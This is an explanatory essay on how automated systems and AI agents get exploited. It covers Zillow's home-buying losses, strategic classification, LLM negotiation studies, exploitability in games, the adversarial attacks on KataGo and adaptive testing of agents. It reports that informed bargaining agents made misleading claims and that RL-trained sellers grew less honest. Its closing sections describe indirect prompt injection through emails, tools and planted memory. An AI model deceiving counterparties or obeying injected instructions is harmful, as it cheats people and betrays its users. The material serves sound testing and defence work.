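Zillow Offers is the best-known case of a company losing money on automated house buying. Zillow, an American property website, started the business in 2018 to buy homes for cash, repair them and resell them. In October 2021 it stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year, citing a backlog of renovations. On 2 November it announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce.

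According to its shareholder letter for the third quarter of 2021, Zillow Group wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for. It had bought 9,680 homes that quarter, so the write-down comes to roughly $31,000 per home bought. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy.

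This may be the house example on a large scale, with homeowners accepting Zillow's offers when they were too high. Independent research supports the general idea. In *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (2020), Greg Buchak and colleagues found that companies of this type kept to markets where houses sell easily and automated valuations are fairly accurate. The researchers argued that a fast offer misses details an algorithm can't capture, which exposes the buyer to adverse selection.

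But Zillow itself said that it had been unable to forecast house prices, and that it had missed in both directions by more than its models had treated as possible. An error in the forecast for a whole market affects every home, whether or not its owner knows anything special about it. The *Wall Street Journal*'s *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (2021) reported another cause, that the company had deliberately raised its offers to win more homes. The renovation backlog also made Zillow hold homes for longer, which increased its costs and its exposure to falling prices.

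These explanations can overlap. The company buys few homes when its forecasts are too low, because owners decline its offers, and many when its forecasts are too high, so it can lose money even if its errors balance out over time. Zillow's purchases rose from 3,805 homes in the second quarter to 9,680 in the third, which fits this pattern but also fits a deliberate push for volume.

Later sale prices of the homes whose owners turned Zillow down would help separate the explanations. If those homes also sold for well below Zillow's estimates, the main problem was the market forecast. If they sold for the estimates or more, owners were mostly accepting the offers that were too high. The shareholder letter doesn't report this comparison. It establishes that Zillow overpaid and that its forecasts failed, but adverse selection plausibly contributed too, by an unknown amount.

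### Strategic classification

The homeowners in these examples choose only whether to deal. Many counterparties can also change what the system sees. Moritz Hardt and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, modelled this as a game with two moves. The system's owner moves first by publishing a rule f that accepts or rejects people on the basis of their features. Each person then sees the rule and can change their features from x to y at a cost c(x, y):

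a person's response = the y that maximises (value of being accepted, if f accepts y) − c(x, y)

The owner wants the rule to give the right answer after people have responded to it, but the right answer depends on the original x. For example, the number of books in the family home may correlate with a student's success, but if a university used that number to select students, parents could just buy more books.

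A hypothetical lender has 100 applicants, one at each whole score from 0 to 99. Those who score 60 or more will repay and the others won't. On past data, a cut-off of 60 is 100% accurate and a cut-off of 70 is 90% accurate, because the higher cut-off rejects ten people who would have repaid.

Suppose a loan is worth 21 to each applicant, and raising a score by one point costs 2 without making the person any more likely to repay. Applicants will then pay for up to ten points. If the lender announces a cut-off of 60, the ten applicants who score between 50 and 59 raise their scores to 60, and the lender makes ten bad loans. If it announces 70, those between 60 and 69 raise theirs to 70, and nobody below 60 finds it worthwhile. The cut-off of 70, which was 90% accurate on past data, is now 100% accurate, and the cut-off of 60 has dropped from 100% to 90%.

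Under the stricter rule, the ten good borrowers who score between 60 and 69 spend a total of 110 to prove that they are good borrowers. The lender also has to know roughly what it costs to gain a point. If a point costs 1 instead of 2, everyone in the 50s can reach 70 as well, and the lender makes bad loans again. Hardt and colleagues showed that near-optimal rules can be computed efficiently for one broad class of cost functions, but that the problem can be computationally intractable in general.

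The order of moves also matters. If a lender keeps its rule secret, applicants have to guess it. Each time a lender retrains its rule on the altered scores, it starts a new round, which is one reason behaviour can drift after deployment.

So far, every change of score has been gaming, meaning that it fools the rule without changing the person. But an applicant who raises a score by paying off debt may really become a better borrower. If all the changes in the example are improvements of this kind, the people in the 50s who reach 60 will repay, and the lower cut-off is the better one:

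| Cut-off | Loans on past data | Loans if changes are gaming | Loans if changes are improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 good | 40 good, 10 bad | 50 good |
| 70 | 30 good | 40 good | 40 good |

A test therefore has to establish what happens to people after they change. The lender could compare how well applicants who recently raised their scores repay with how well applicants who had the same scores all along do. If the two groups repay equally well, that suggests the first group really improved, though people who make the effort may differ in other ways. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt (2020) argued in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that designing a rule that reliably encourages improvement requires knowing which features cause the outcome and which only accompany it. Past data alone often can't distinguish the two.

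### Bargaining against stronger and weaker agents

In a negotiation, the counterparty can respond to every offer. Researchers can study this cheaply by having language-model agents bargain with each other. Typically the buyer has a maximum price and the seller a minimum. The gap between the two limits is the surplus, and any price in between gives each side a share. Since the researchers set both limits, they can calculate exactly how much each side gained.

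Weaker agents generally negotiate worse deals. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over electronics, vehicles and property. They used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones, then compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal for every pairing. Against a strong opponent, the weak sellers got prices 7–14% lower than a strong seller did, and the weak buyers paid 1–2% more than a strong buyer did.

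The average price in these deals was about $1.4 million, so property deals largely determine the percentages. A seller's costs don't fall with the price, so a 14% lower price cuts profit by more than 14%. The comparison leaves out failed negotiations, and some of the worst mistakes were deals that an agent should have refused. The smallest Qwen model in this comparison exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of cases and GPT-3.5 in about 6%, compared with less than 3% for the stronger models.

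The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used newer models and real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and their agents then traded without further human input. The company ran four versions of the market, and in two of them each person's agent was equally likely to be Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Both differences are more than 10% of the average price, which was about $20.

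The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals almost identically for the two models, at 4.06 for Haiku and 4.05 for Opus, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. A company that judges a negotiating agent by user satisfaction could therefore miss a loss. The gap might be larger among strangers with more at stake, because these participants were colleagues trading small items and Anthropic didn't set out to make the market adversarial.

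A more capable model isn't always the better bargainer. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the buyer knew how strong demand was. Capability did greatly reduce how often models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side, from 19.2% of negotiations in the weakest tier to 0.6% in the middle tier and none in the top tier.

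How much of the surplus a model captured depended more on which provider made it than on how capable it was. Google's top model captured 67% of the surplus when it bought from other providers' top models. Alibaba's top model, though highly capable, kept only 27% when it sold to other providers' top models. Instructions about how patient to be mattered even more than the provider, accounting for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment could explain.

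A company could therefore get a misleadingly good result by testing its agent against only one provider's model, or only against a counterparty instructed to settle quickly. It needs to vary both the counterparty's model and its instructions, and to report the result for each combination as well as the average.

### Unequal information

Adverse selection depends on one side knowing more and using that knowledge. Likewise, in bargaining theory the better-informed side should capture most of the surplus. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested whether language models behave this way. Two copies of the same model negotiated for up to six rounds over groceries such as a bag of rice. In some trials, one side knew the other's limit, while the other knew only a range. They tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in 320 trials each.

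The result was the opposite of the prediction for all five. When the seller knew the buyer's limit, Opus 4.7 sellers got 28% of the surplus and the buyers 69%, with the rest lost to failed deals. With GPT-5.5, the sellers got 41% and the buyers 59%. When the buyer was the informed side, the sellers did better. The researchers attribute this to the uninformed side opening with an ambitious offer and the informed side conceding towards it.

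The informed agents made misleading claims, but these didn't win them better prices. A language model that could see both limits rated their honesty from 0 to 4, where 2 meant withholding information without lying. They averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, which indicates misleading claims. The uninformed agents scored between 2.2 and 2.7 for credulity, where 2 meant evaluating claims critically, so they were slightly too trusting.

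Credulity can still do harm. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train a small Qwen model to get better prices. With one training method, an informed seller pushed the average price above the most the untrained buyer should have paid, so the buyer lost money by dealing. The seller's honesty score also fell by up to 0.72 points, although the experiment never rewarded deception itself. An agent that does well against today's off-the-shelf models may therefore do much worse against a counterparty trained for profit.

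*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) examines why knowledge of the other side helps so little. In the study, agents negotiated the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. With that many terms, an agent that knows what the other side cares about should be able to concede terms that matter little to it and demand something valuable in return. In some trials, the researchers gave one side a ranked list of the other's priorities.

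They scored each deal from 0, no better than walking away, to 1, the agent's ideal. When only the seller had the list, the seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402 and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. With 100 trials in each condition, the seller's drop could be due to chance, but the buyer's gain probably isn't. The results show no sign that the information helped the seller.

In their written reasoning, the agents identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly, so they had understood the list. They then conceded on those priorities without getting much in return, and the final price followed the first price mentioned far more closely than it followed what either side valued. Telling the agents to plan an explicit exchange before each offer didn't make the deals more efficient, and when both sides had the lists, the share of negotiations that failed rose from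 13% to 20%. These results come mainly from one model, Qwen3-235B, with a replication on DeepSeek-R1, but they are a good reason not to treat an agent's correct description of its counterparty as evidence that it can bargain.

### A buyer trained to bargain

Training can also make an agent harder to push around. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer based on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It practised on 802 Amazon products against a seller that could not go below its cost. When a deal was possible, the reward was the buyer's share of the surplus:

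reward = (buyer's budget − price paid) ÷ (buyer's budget − seller's cost)

The buyer earned 0 if the two sides failed to agree and −1 if it offered more than its budget. The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, which caused many negotiations to collapse. It then learned to concede enough to save the deal, and later to keep the seller talking while it pressed for a lower price.

On 128 new products the trained buyer's average reward was 0.77, compared with 0.01 before training and 0.40 for GPT-5.4 with a high reasoning setting. The researchers also replaced the seller with GPT-5.4, which the buyer had never met, and wrote instructions for three difficult kinds of seller:

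| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Begging | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Insulting | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The trained buyer came out ahead against every seller. It held up well against begging and reasonably well against insults, but its reward fell by about 85% against a seller that refused to make concessions. Its toughness also lost it deals. It reached agreement with GPT-5.4 in 75% of negotiations, while GPT-5.4 as a buyer did so in 91%. That could be a bad tradeoff for a company that badly needs the goods.

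These sellers were hostile in manner, but none had studied this particular buyer. A seller that had would know that the buyer opens very low and then raises its offer, so it could wait for a higher one. Measuring how much such a seller gains requires a separate test of exploitability. Fixed hostile characters are still worth including, because a test with only the default seller would have missed the drop from 0.77 to 0.12.

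### Markets with many agents

With many counterparties, an agent also has to choose whom to talk to. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, where customers' agents look for restaurants or contractors and businesses' agents answer them. A customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating. An order that meets every requirement is worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order is worth nothing. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

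When the researchers gave each agent the three businesses that matched best, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. Customers gained less when agents had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

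All the models also strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over good ones. A self-interested business that noticed this would focus on answering quickly and have little reason to improve its offer. Customers could then get worse results on average even though their agents had not changed. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, found a similar weakness in models acting as sellers. With a limited number of messages to divide among several buyers, leading models fixed on an early high bid instead of finding out who could pay the most.

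Some sellers, such as mechanics and doctors, diagnose the problem, sell the remedy and may be the only ones who know whether it was necessary. In Akerlof's market the quality of the car is fixed before the sale, but these sellers can decide to cheat afterwards. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates such markets with GPT-5.1 agents. Each market had four sellers and four customers, and each customer had an even chance of a small or a big problem. Solving it was worth 10 to the customer. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both.

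Suppose customers can see which treatment they received. A seller who charges 3 and 7 makes a profit of 1 on either treatment and has no reason to cheat, so the customer gains 10 − 5 = 5 on average. A seller who charges 3 and 6 looks cheaper but makes a profit only on the cheap treatment. If that seller always uses it, half the customers' problems remain unsolved, and the average gain is 5 − 3 = 2. A careful customer would therefore compare the sellers' profit margins, but the GPT-5.1 customers looked mainly at price levels.

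When the agents met only once, most of these markets broke down because customers stayed away. Over 16 rounds, falling prices brought most customers in, but the sellers kept cheating. Letting customers recognise sellers from earlier rounds had small and inconsistent effects. In the one-off markets, a rule that forced sellers to fix the problem brought every customer in. Telling the sellers to care about customers' welfare nearly eliminated undertreatment, but a company that deploys a buying agent can't write the sellers' instructions.

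## Exploitability: how much a best-responding opponent can gain

A seller who had studied the trained buyer from the bargaining experiment could choose the most profitable reply to its policy. Game theorists call this reply a best response, and exploitability measures how much an opponent gains by playing it.

The measure is clearest in two-player zero-sum games such as poker and Go. If u(σ, π) is the average payoff to an opponent who plays σ against the policy π, then:

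exploitability of π = (max over σ of u(σ, π)) − v

Here v is the opponent's average payoff when both sides play optimally, which is zero in a game that favours neither side.

Two policies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching to another policy while the other player's policy stays the same. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero because no opponent can average more than v against it. It is also a minimax policy, where the conditions are the opponent's possible policies.

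### Rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A policy plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Its past opponents played scissors half the time, and rock and paper a quarter of the time each. Against them, rock earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round, paper earns 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, and scissors breaks even. The policy therefore earns an average of 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 per round.

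| Opponent | Policy's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Plays all three equally | 0 |
| Past opponents | +0.0625 |
| Always scissors | +0.25 |
| Always rock | 0 |
| Always paper | −0.25 |

No mixture of moves can beat the best single move against a fixed policy, so only the last three rows need checking. The best response is to play paper every time, and the policy's exploitability is 0.25.

A test against the past opponents would miss this. Over 10,000 rounds, the measured profit would be 0.0625 per round with a standard error of about 0.008, so the tester could be very confident of a profit. Playing more rounds would shrink the standard error but provide no information about results against an opponent who always plays paper.

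Tuning the policy on past opponents makes it more exploitable. Playing rock every time scores highest against them, earning 0.25, but loses every round to paper. A policy that plays rock with probability λ and otherwise picks one of the three moves at random earns 0.25λ from past opponents and has an exploitability of λ. The example policy has a λ of 0.25. Every extra 0.01 a policy earns from past opponents adds 0.04 to what a best-responding opponent can win.

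That can still be a good trade-off if opponents rarely adapt. *StratFormer* (2026) describes the same trade-off in games with hidden information, where equilibrium play is safe but may win less than it could against weak players. One compromise is to set an exploitability budget. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) tests this in Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game. Against one set of flawed opponents, a best response could win between 0.20 and 1.84 chips per hand, and the researchers gave their agent an exploitability budget of 0.15.

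### What win rates hide

Rock-paper-scissors contains a cycle: rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. Rating systems such as chess's Elo can't represent a cycle, because they give each player one number and predict results from the difference. If three players always beat each other in a cycle and play each other equally often, they end up with equal ratings. The ratings then predict an even contest in every match, although each result is certain.

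A win rate against a fixed pool has the same weakness and also depends on who is in the pool. In a pool of 60 bots that always play scissors, 20 that always play rock and 20 that always play paper, a newcomer that always plays rock wins 60% of its matches and loses 20%. If the 60 scissors bots played paper instead, it would lose 80%. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about card games and other games with hidden information, where testing against fixed opponents can reward a brittle agent that has only learned their flaws.

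Developers often train game-playing agents by self-play, in which an agent plays copies of itself. Cycles can mislead these developers too. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that keeps learning the best reply to its latest version will go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before, but exploitability stays at 1. In fictitious play, an older method, each new version learns a best response to the average of all earlier versions. In two-player zero-sum games, the exploitability of that average falls towards zero, though sometimes very slowly.

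Even an accurate win rate is weak evidence of how good the decisions behind it were, since a poker player who bets the same way with every hand still wins some hands. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) therefore scored each decision three small language models made in five games, including two simple forms of poker. With the models' randomness turned off, the action never changed with the state of the game in 16 of 46 combinations of model, game and opponent. Adding a little randomness reduced that to 5.

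After each model chose an action, the researchers asked it in a separate query what it believed about the opponent's hidden cards or moves. The query did not show the action. The models had put between 39% and 53% of their probability on a best response to the stated belief, compared with the 36% to 38% expected by chance. Because the two answers came from separate queries, the models may have acted on a different belief instead of ignoring the one they stated.

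### Exact measurement in smaller games

Once a policy is fixed, its opponent faces an ordinary decision problem. In a small enough game, a computer can solve that problem by working backwards from the end and choosing the opponent's best action in every situation. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) provides programs that do this for five games with millions of situations each, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves. The calculation takes less than two minutes on ordinary hardware.

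Moving first is an advantage in some of these games, so they average over both seats:

exploitability = (best opponent's payoff moving first + best opponent's payoff moving second) ÷ 2

Any advantage of moving first cancels out, and zero again means that no opponent can do better than break even.

Rudolph and colleagues measured exploitability exactly across more than 7,000 training runs and found that specialised training methods for games with hidden information failed to outperform well-tuned general ones. Many researchers had believed that these games needed specialised methods because ordinary reinforcement learning would produce exploitable agents. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier comparisons went wrong partly because they relied on head-to-head matches, where cycles make it hard to tell which agent is stronger.

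### Poker programs in 2016

No-limit Texas hold'em for two players has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many to calculate exploitability exactly. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, a substitute that takes little computation. Its attacker can look up how likely the tested program is to take each action with each possible hand.

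The attacker starts by treating all of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards as equally likely, except those that conflict with its own cards. After each action by the program, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the program would take that action with it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the program raises 80% of the time with two aces and 20% of the time with two threes, a raise quadruples the odds of aces relative to threes. The attacker then picks the action with the highest expected value, using the simplifying assumption that either the program folds at once or neither player raises again.

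Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, the big blind being the larger of two compulsory opening bets. A player who folds every hand loses 750, having paid the big blind in half the hands and half a big blind in the others. The matches between the top three programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition were all decided by less than 24. Lisý and Bowling tested two of those three and two older programs:

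| Program | Most the attacker won per hand |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot (second in 2016) | 4,020 |
| Act1 (third in 2016) | 3,302 |

Each program would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand. The competition did not reveal this because none of the entrants was built to exploit the others. Slumbot had beaten Act1 head to head but lost more to the attacker. Much of the loss occurred because the programs treated groups of similar hands as identical to make the game small enough to solve.

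### Why an attacker gives only a lower bound

The attacker plays legal poker, so on average it can't win more than a best response would. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability. The true figure may be much higher, so a bad policy can look good if the attacker is weak.

Two of Lisý and Bowling's results show how large the gap can be. When their attacker could choose among 56 bet sizes from the first round, it won 619 per hand from Hyperborean 2013, because it bet heavily too early. It won the 5,062 in the table when they made it wait until the third round to bet.

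The second result is for a program that didn't group its hands but had planned for only a few bet sizes. When limited to those sizes, the attacker lost 536 per hand, so that trial alone would have revealed no weakness, even though an exact best response with the same limits would have won 90. With 56 sizes, the attacker won 2,403.

One precaution is to test the attacker on a policy whose exploitability is known. Lisý and Bowling used a player that always calls, with stacks of 200 big blinds. The best response is to wait until all the cards are dealt and then bet everything on the better half of hands, which win about three times in four. That gains 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. Their attacker won 34 when it bet from the start and 49 when it waited for the third round, so the first version missed about a third of the available gain.

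Researchers now usually train an attacker with reinforcement learning instead of designing it by hand. *NashPG* (2025), for example, calculates exploitability exactly in small games, and in large games it trains a new attacker against a frozen copy of the policy. A trained attacker can find weaknesses nobody thought of, but its winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability.

### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

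*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known trained attackers, which were used against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Players take turns placing stones on a board and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations, and it gets stronger with more search steps per move. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that the team expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit, because the whole aim of the design in a zero-sum game is to beat opponents who want to win, and because search should catch some of the network's mistakes.

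The attacker started with a random network and played many games against frozen copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but it couldn't see the network's weights. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones once it was winning often enough.

The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

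The patch appeared to stop the first attack completely, so the researchers trained a second attacker against the patched version. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the stones. Training this attacker took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which makes it much stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million steps per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

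If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and both sides play each colour equally often, optimal play scores zero on average. If an opponent wins 97.3% of games against a system, the system's exploitability is then at least 0.946, out of a maximum of 1.

The attacker is generally a poor Go player that amateurs beat easily, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Thousands of rated games against ordinary players would never have exposed this weakness. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had found the weakness before.

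A Go expert on the team learned the ring attack from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. For a company, a clean record with past customers is therefore weak evidence that its policy is hard to exploit, and once someone finds an exploit, it can spread quickly to many counterparties.

### What the Go defences achieved

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions typical of the ring attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, in case the original network's design caused the blind spot. The table shows how often the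 attackers won and how many search steps KataGo used per move.

| Defence | Original ring attack | Newly trained attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions | 0% | 91% at 512 steps; 65% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 (later version) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 81% at 512 steps; 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 steps | 78% at 65,536 steps |

All three defended programs beat the original attacker nearly every time, so they would all have passed a test that reused it. But each lost often to an attacker trained specifically against it. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring, which people can easily learn to avoid. The 91% result came from a different attack, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason.

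The vision transformer also lost, which largely rules out the old network design as the cause. The researchers suspect self-play, because an agent that plays only copies of itself has little incentive to explore positions that all the copies misjudge.

But the defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that beat the nine-round version 81% of the time at 512 search steps won only 4% of games at 4,096 steps, where the original attacker had beaten the undefended KataGo almost every time. The 42% win rate at 65,536 steps required a different attacker, which took about 26% as much computing power as the defended program. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any single known attack takes little computing power, and they think that training against enough different attacks might work. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning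 to resist them.

Testers should report the time and computing power an attack takes alongside the attacker's gain, because these can vary so much. A weakness that anyone can exploit after a day of practice is more urgent than one that takes a year of computing time, even if both lead to the same loss.

### Equal strength, unequal exploitability

A newer experiment suggests that two agents can be evenly matched head to head and still differ widely in how often a trained attacker beats them. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, Rubin (2026) studied Legends of Code and Magic, a card game made for AI competitions. The 2022 champion, ByteRL, chooses moves with a trained network and no search. Rubin's agent also samples hands the opponent might hold and searches for a plan that works well against them on average.

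One version of the agent won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL. Rubin then trained a separate attacker against a frozen copy of each until the attacker's win rate levelled off. The attacker won about 90% of games against ByteRL, but only 62% against the agent with search. Another configuration won 57% of its games against ByteRL but was easier to exploit, with the attacker winning 69%.

Rubin trained only one attacker per defender, and the head-to-head games used different search settings and assumptions about the opponent's deck, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Because 62% is a lower bound, the result also doesn't show whether the agent with search has fewer weaknesses or just weaknesses that are harder for this kind of attacker to learn. Finding out would require testing it against more attackers of different kinds.

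### Choosing among hundreds of attackers

The number of attackers matters because a trained attacker depends on its settings, such as how fast it learns, and with bad settings it may find no weaknesses. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) measured how much this affects test results. The tests used simulated robots that learn to run or hop, and the attackers slightly altered each robot's readings of its own position and movement instead of playing against it. The results may not carry over to games or markets, but choosing an attacker is the same problem there.

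One study trained agents with six different defences and tested each against 432 configurations of one attack method. The strongest 5% of configurations against one defence (about 22) were mostly not among the strongest against another. A tester who tunes an attacker on an old system and reuses it on a new one may therefore conclude that the new system is safer when the attack is merely a poor fit.

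Averaging over the attackers also hid failures. Andam and colleagues compared five agents across the 432 attacks, and one never failed badly. Both the mean and the median ranked another agent first, even though some attacks made it fail catastrophically. An average over configurations measures performance against an attacker who picks settings at random, but a real attacker will keep the settings that work. The researchers recommend reporting the worst result and the tail average (CVaR) over attackers.

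Their main comparison used three attack methods and 2,328 trained attackers per agent, whereas earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. In two of the three simulated robots, the defence that scored best in normal conditions scored worst under attack. On the robot HalfCheetah, it scored 5,666 normally and −89 against its strongest attacker. The researchers' own method scored 4,781 normally and 4,111 against its strongest attacker.

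These figures may be biased in two directions. The researchers chose each method's final settings by its results against the full set of attackers, which may have made those settings look better than they are. The worst of 432 noisy results, however, will look worse than it really is, partly through bad luck. Running each attack for 1,000 episodes, as the researchers did, limits this second bias, and a tester can remove it by running the strongest attacker again on fresh cases.

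### More players and other motives

Exploitability is harder to interpret with more than two players. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tests an agent for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, by training a best response against one or more copies of it. In a three-player game, this shows how much one opponent can gain while the other players play the agent's strategy. The test doesn't cover two opponents working together, who may be able to hurt even an agent that plays its part of an equilibrium perfectly.

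Most business decisions also aren't zero-sum. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* gives a general formula that doesn't require the players' interests to be opposed:

exploitability = average over players of (the most the player could get by switching policy − what the player gets now)

Exploitability is zero only at a Nash equilibrium, and calculating it requires knowing every player's payoffs. It measures how much players would gain by changing their behaviour, but outside zero-sum games that gain can differ from the loss the change would cause the system's owner.

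Take an insurer that pays small claims without checking them. Suppose a counterparty has three options:

| Action | Counterparty's gain | Insurer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Make no claim | 0 | 0 |
| Invent a claim | 450 | 500 |
| Flood the insurer with disputes | −1,000 | 8,000 |

An exploitability figure for a system like an insurer's is meaningful only if the tester also states what the opponent is trying to achieve. An opponent who wants money will invent a claim, which costs the insurer 500. A saboteur who wants to hurt the insurer will flood it with disputes, which costs it 8,000. If the insurer assumes a zero-sum game, it will arrive at 8,000 and may spend heavily to protect itself from an attack that no ordinary fraudster would pay for. If it considers only self-interested claimants, it will arrive at 500 and be unprepared for a saboteur.

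## Testing with attackers who adapt

Once an insurer has decided whether it is worried about fraudsters or saboteurs, it needs a threat model, which states what such a person knows, can do and may spend. In poker or Go, the rules supply most of the threat model because they fix the moves an opponent can make. But an agent that handles claims reads whatever people send it, and nobody can list everything a person might write in a letter.

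### Specifying the test

Suppose an insurer's agent reads claimants' letters, looks up their policies and can pay up to 500 without asking anyone. The plan for an adversarial test might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Payment of an invalid claim |
| Knowledge | How the insurer filters letters, but not the model's internal workings |
| Access | Can send letters and attachments, but can't change the agent's instructions |
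| Feedback | Sees the decision on each letter |
| Budget | 250 letters per scenario |
| Success | The ledger shows a payment |
| Legitimate work | 500 honest claims, with and without an attack under way |

An attacker's knowledge and feedback can greatly change a test's result. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between attackers who can inspect a model's internal workings, those who see the probabilities behind its answers, and those who see only the answers. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker knows the defence and can try it repeatedly, but can alter only the outside material the agent reads. It also notes that researchers call an attacker "adaptive" either for having studied the defence or for revising the attack after each reply. A claimant who rewrites a rejected letter without knowing how the insurer's filter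 works is adaptive in the second sense.

An attack's success should be judged by what happened, such as a payment in the ledger, because an agent can promise a refund without issuing one. Language models can judge results cheaply, but Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can fool the judge too, and they checked their own successes by hand. A stricter criterion lowers the measured success rate without making the agent safer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition that concentrated on attacks the agent also conceals from its user, but an insurer would lose the same 500 whether or not the agent concealed the payment.

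Testers have to measure legitimate work alongside the attacks because an agent that refuses every request never falls for one. He and colleagues use two measures:

benign utility = share of legitimate tasks completed when there is no attack

utility under attack = share of legitimate tasks completed when there is one

These can expose a defence that stops attacks by preventing the agent from doing its work. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports a comparison from He and colleagues' results. PromptGuard, a filter that discards any document it flags, stopped slightly more attacks than their own defence did. But the agent protected by PromptGuard finished only 16% of its users' tasks while under attack, compared with 58% for the agent protected by theirs.

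In a direct attack, the user tries to talk the agent into breaking its rules, and the agent only has to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is honest, but someone else hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent reads. This is harder to handle because the agent must ignore those instructions and still use the rest of the material. An attacker can also tamper with a tool the agent uses, take over another agent that it trusts, or plant something in its long-term memory that takes effect weeks later.

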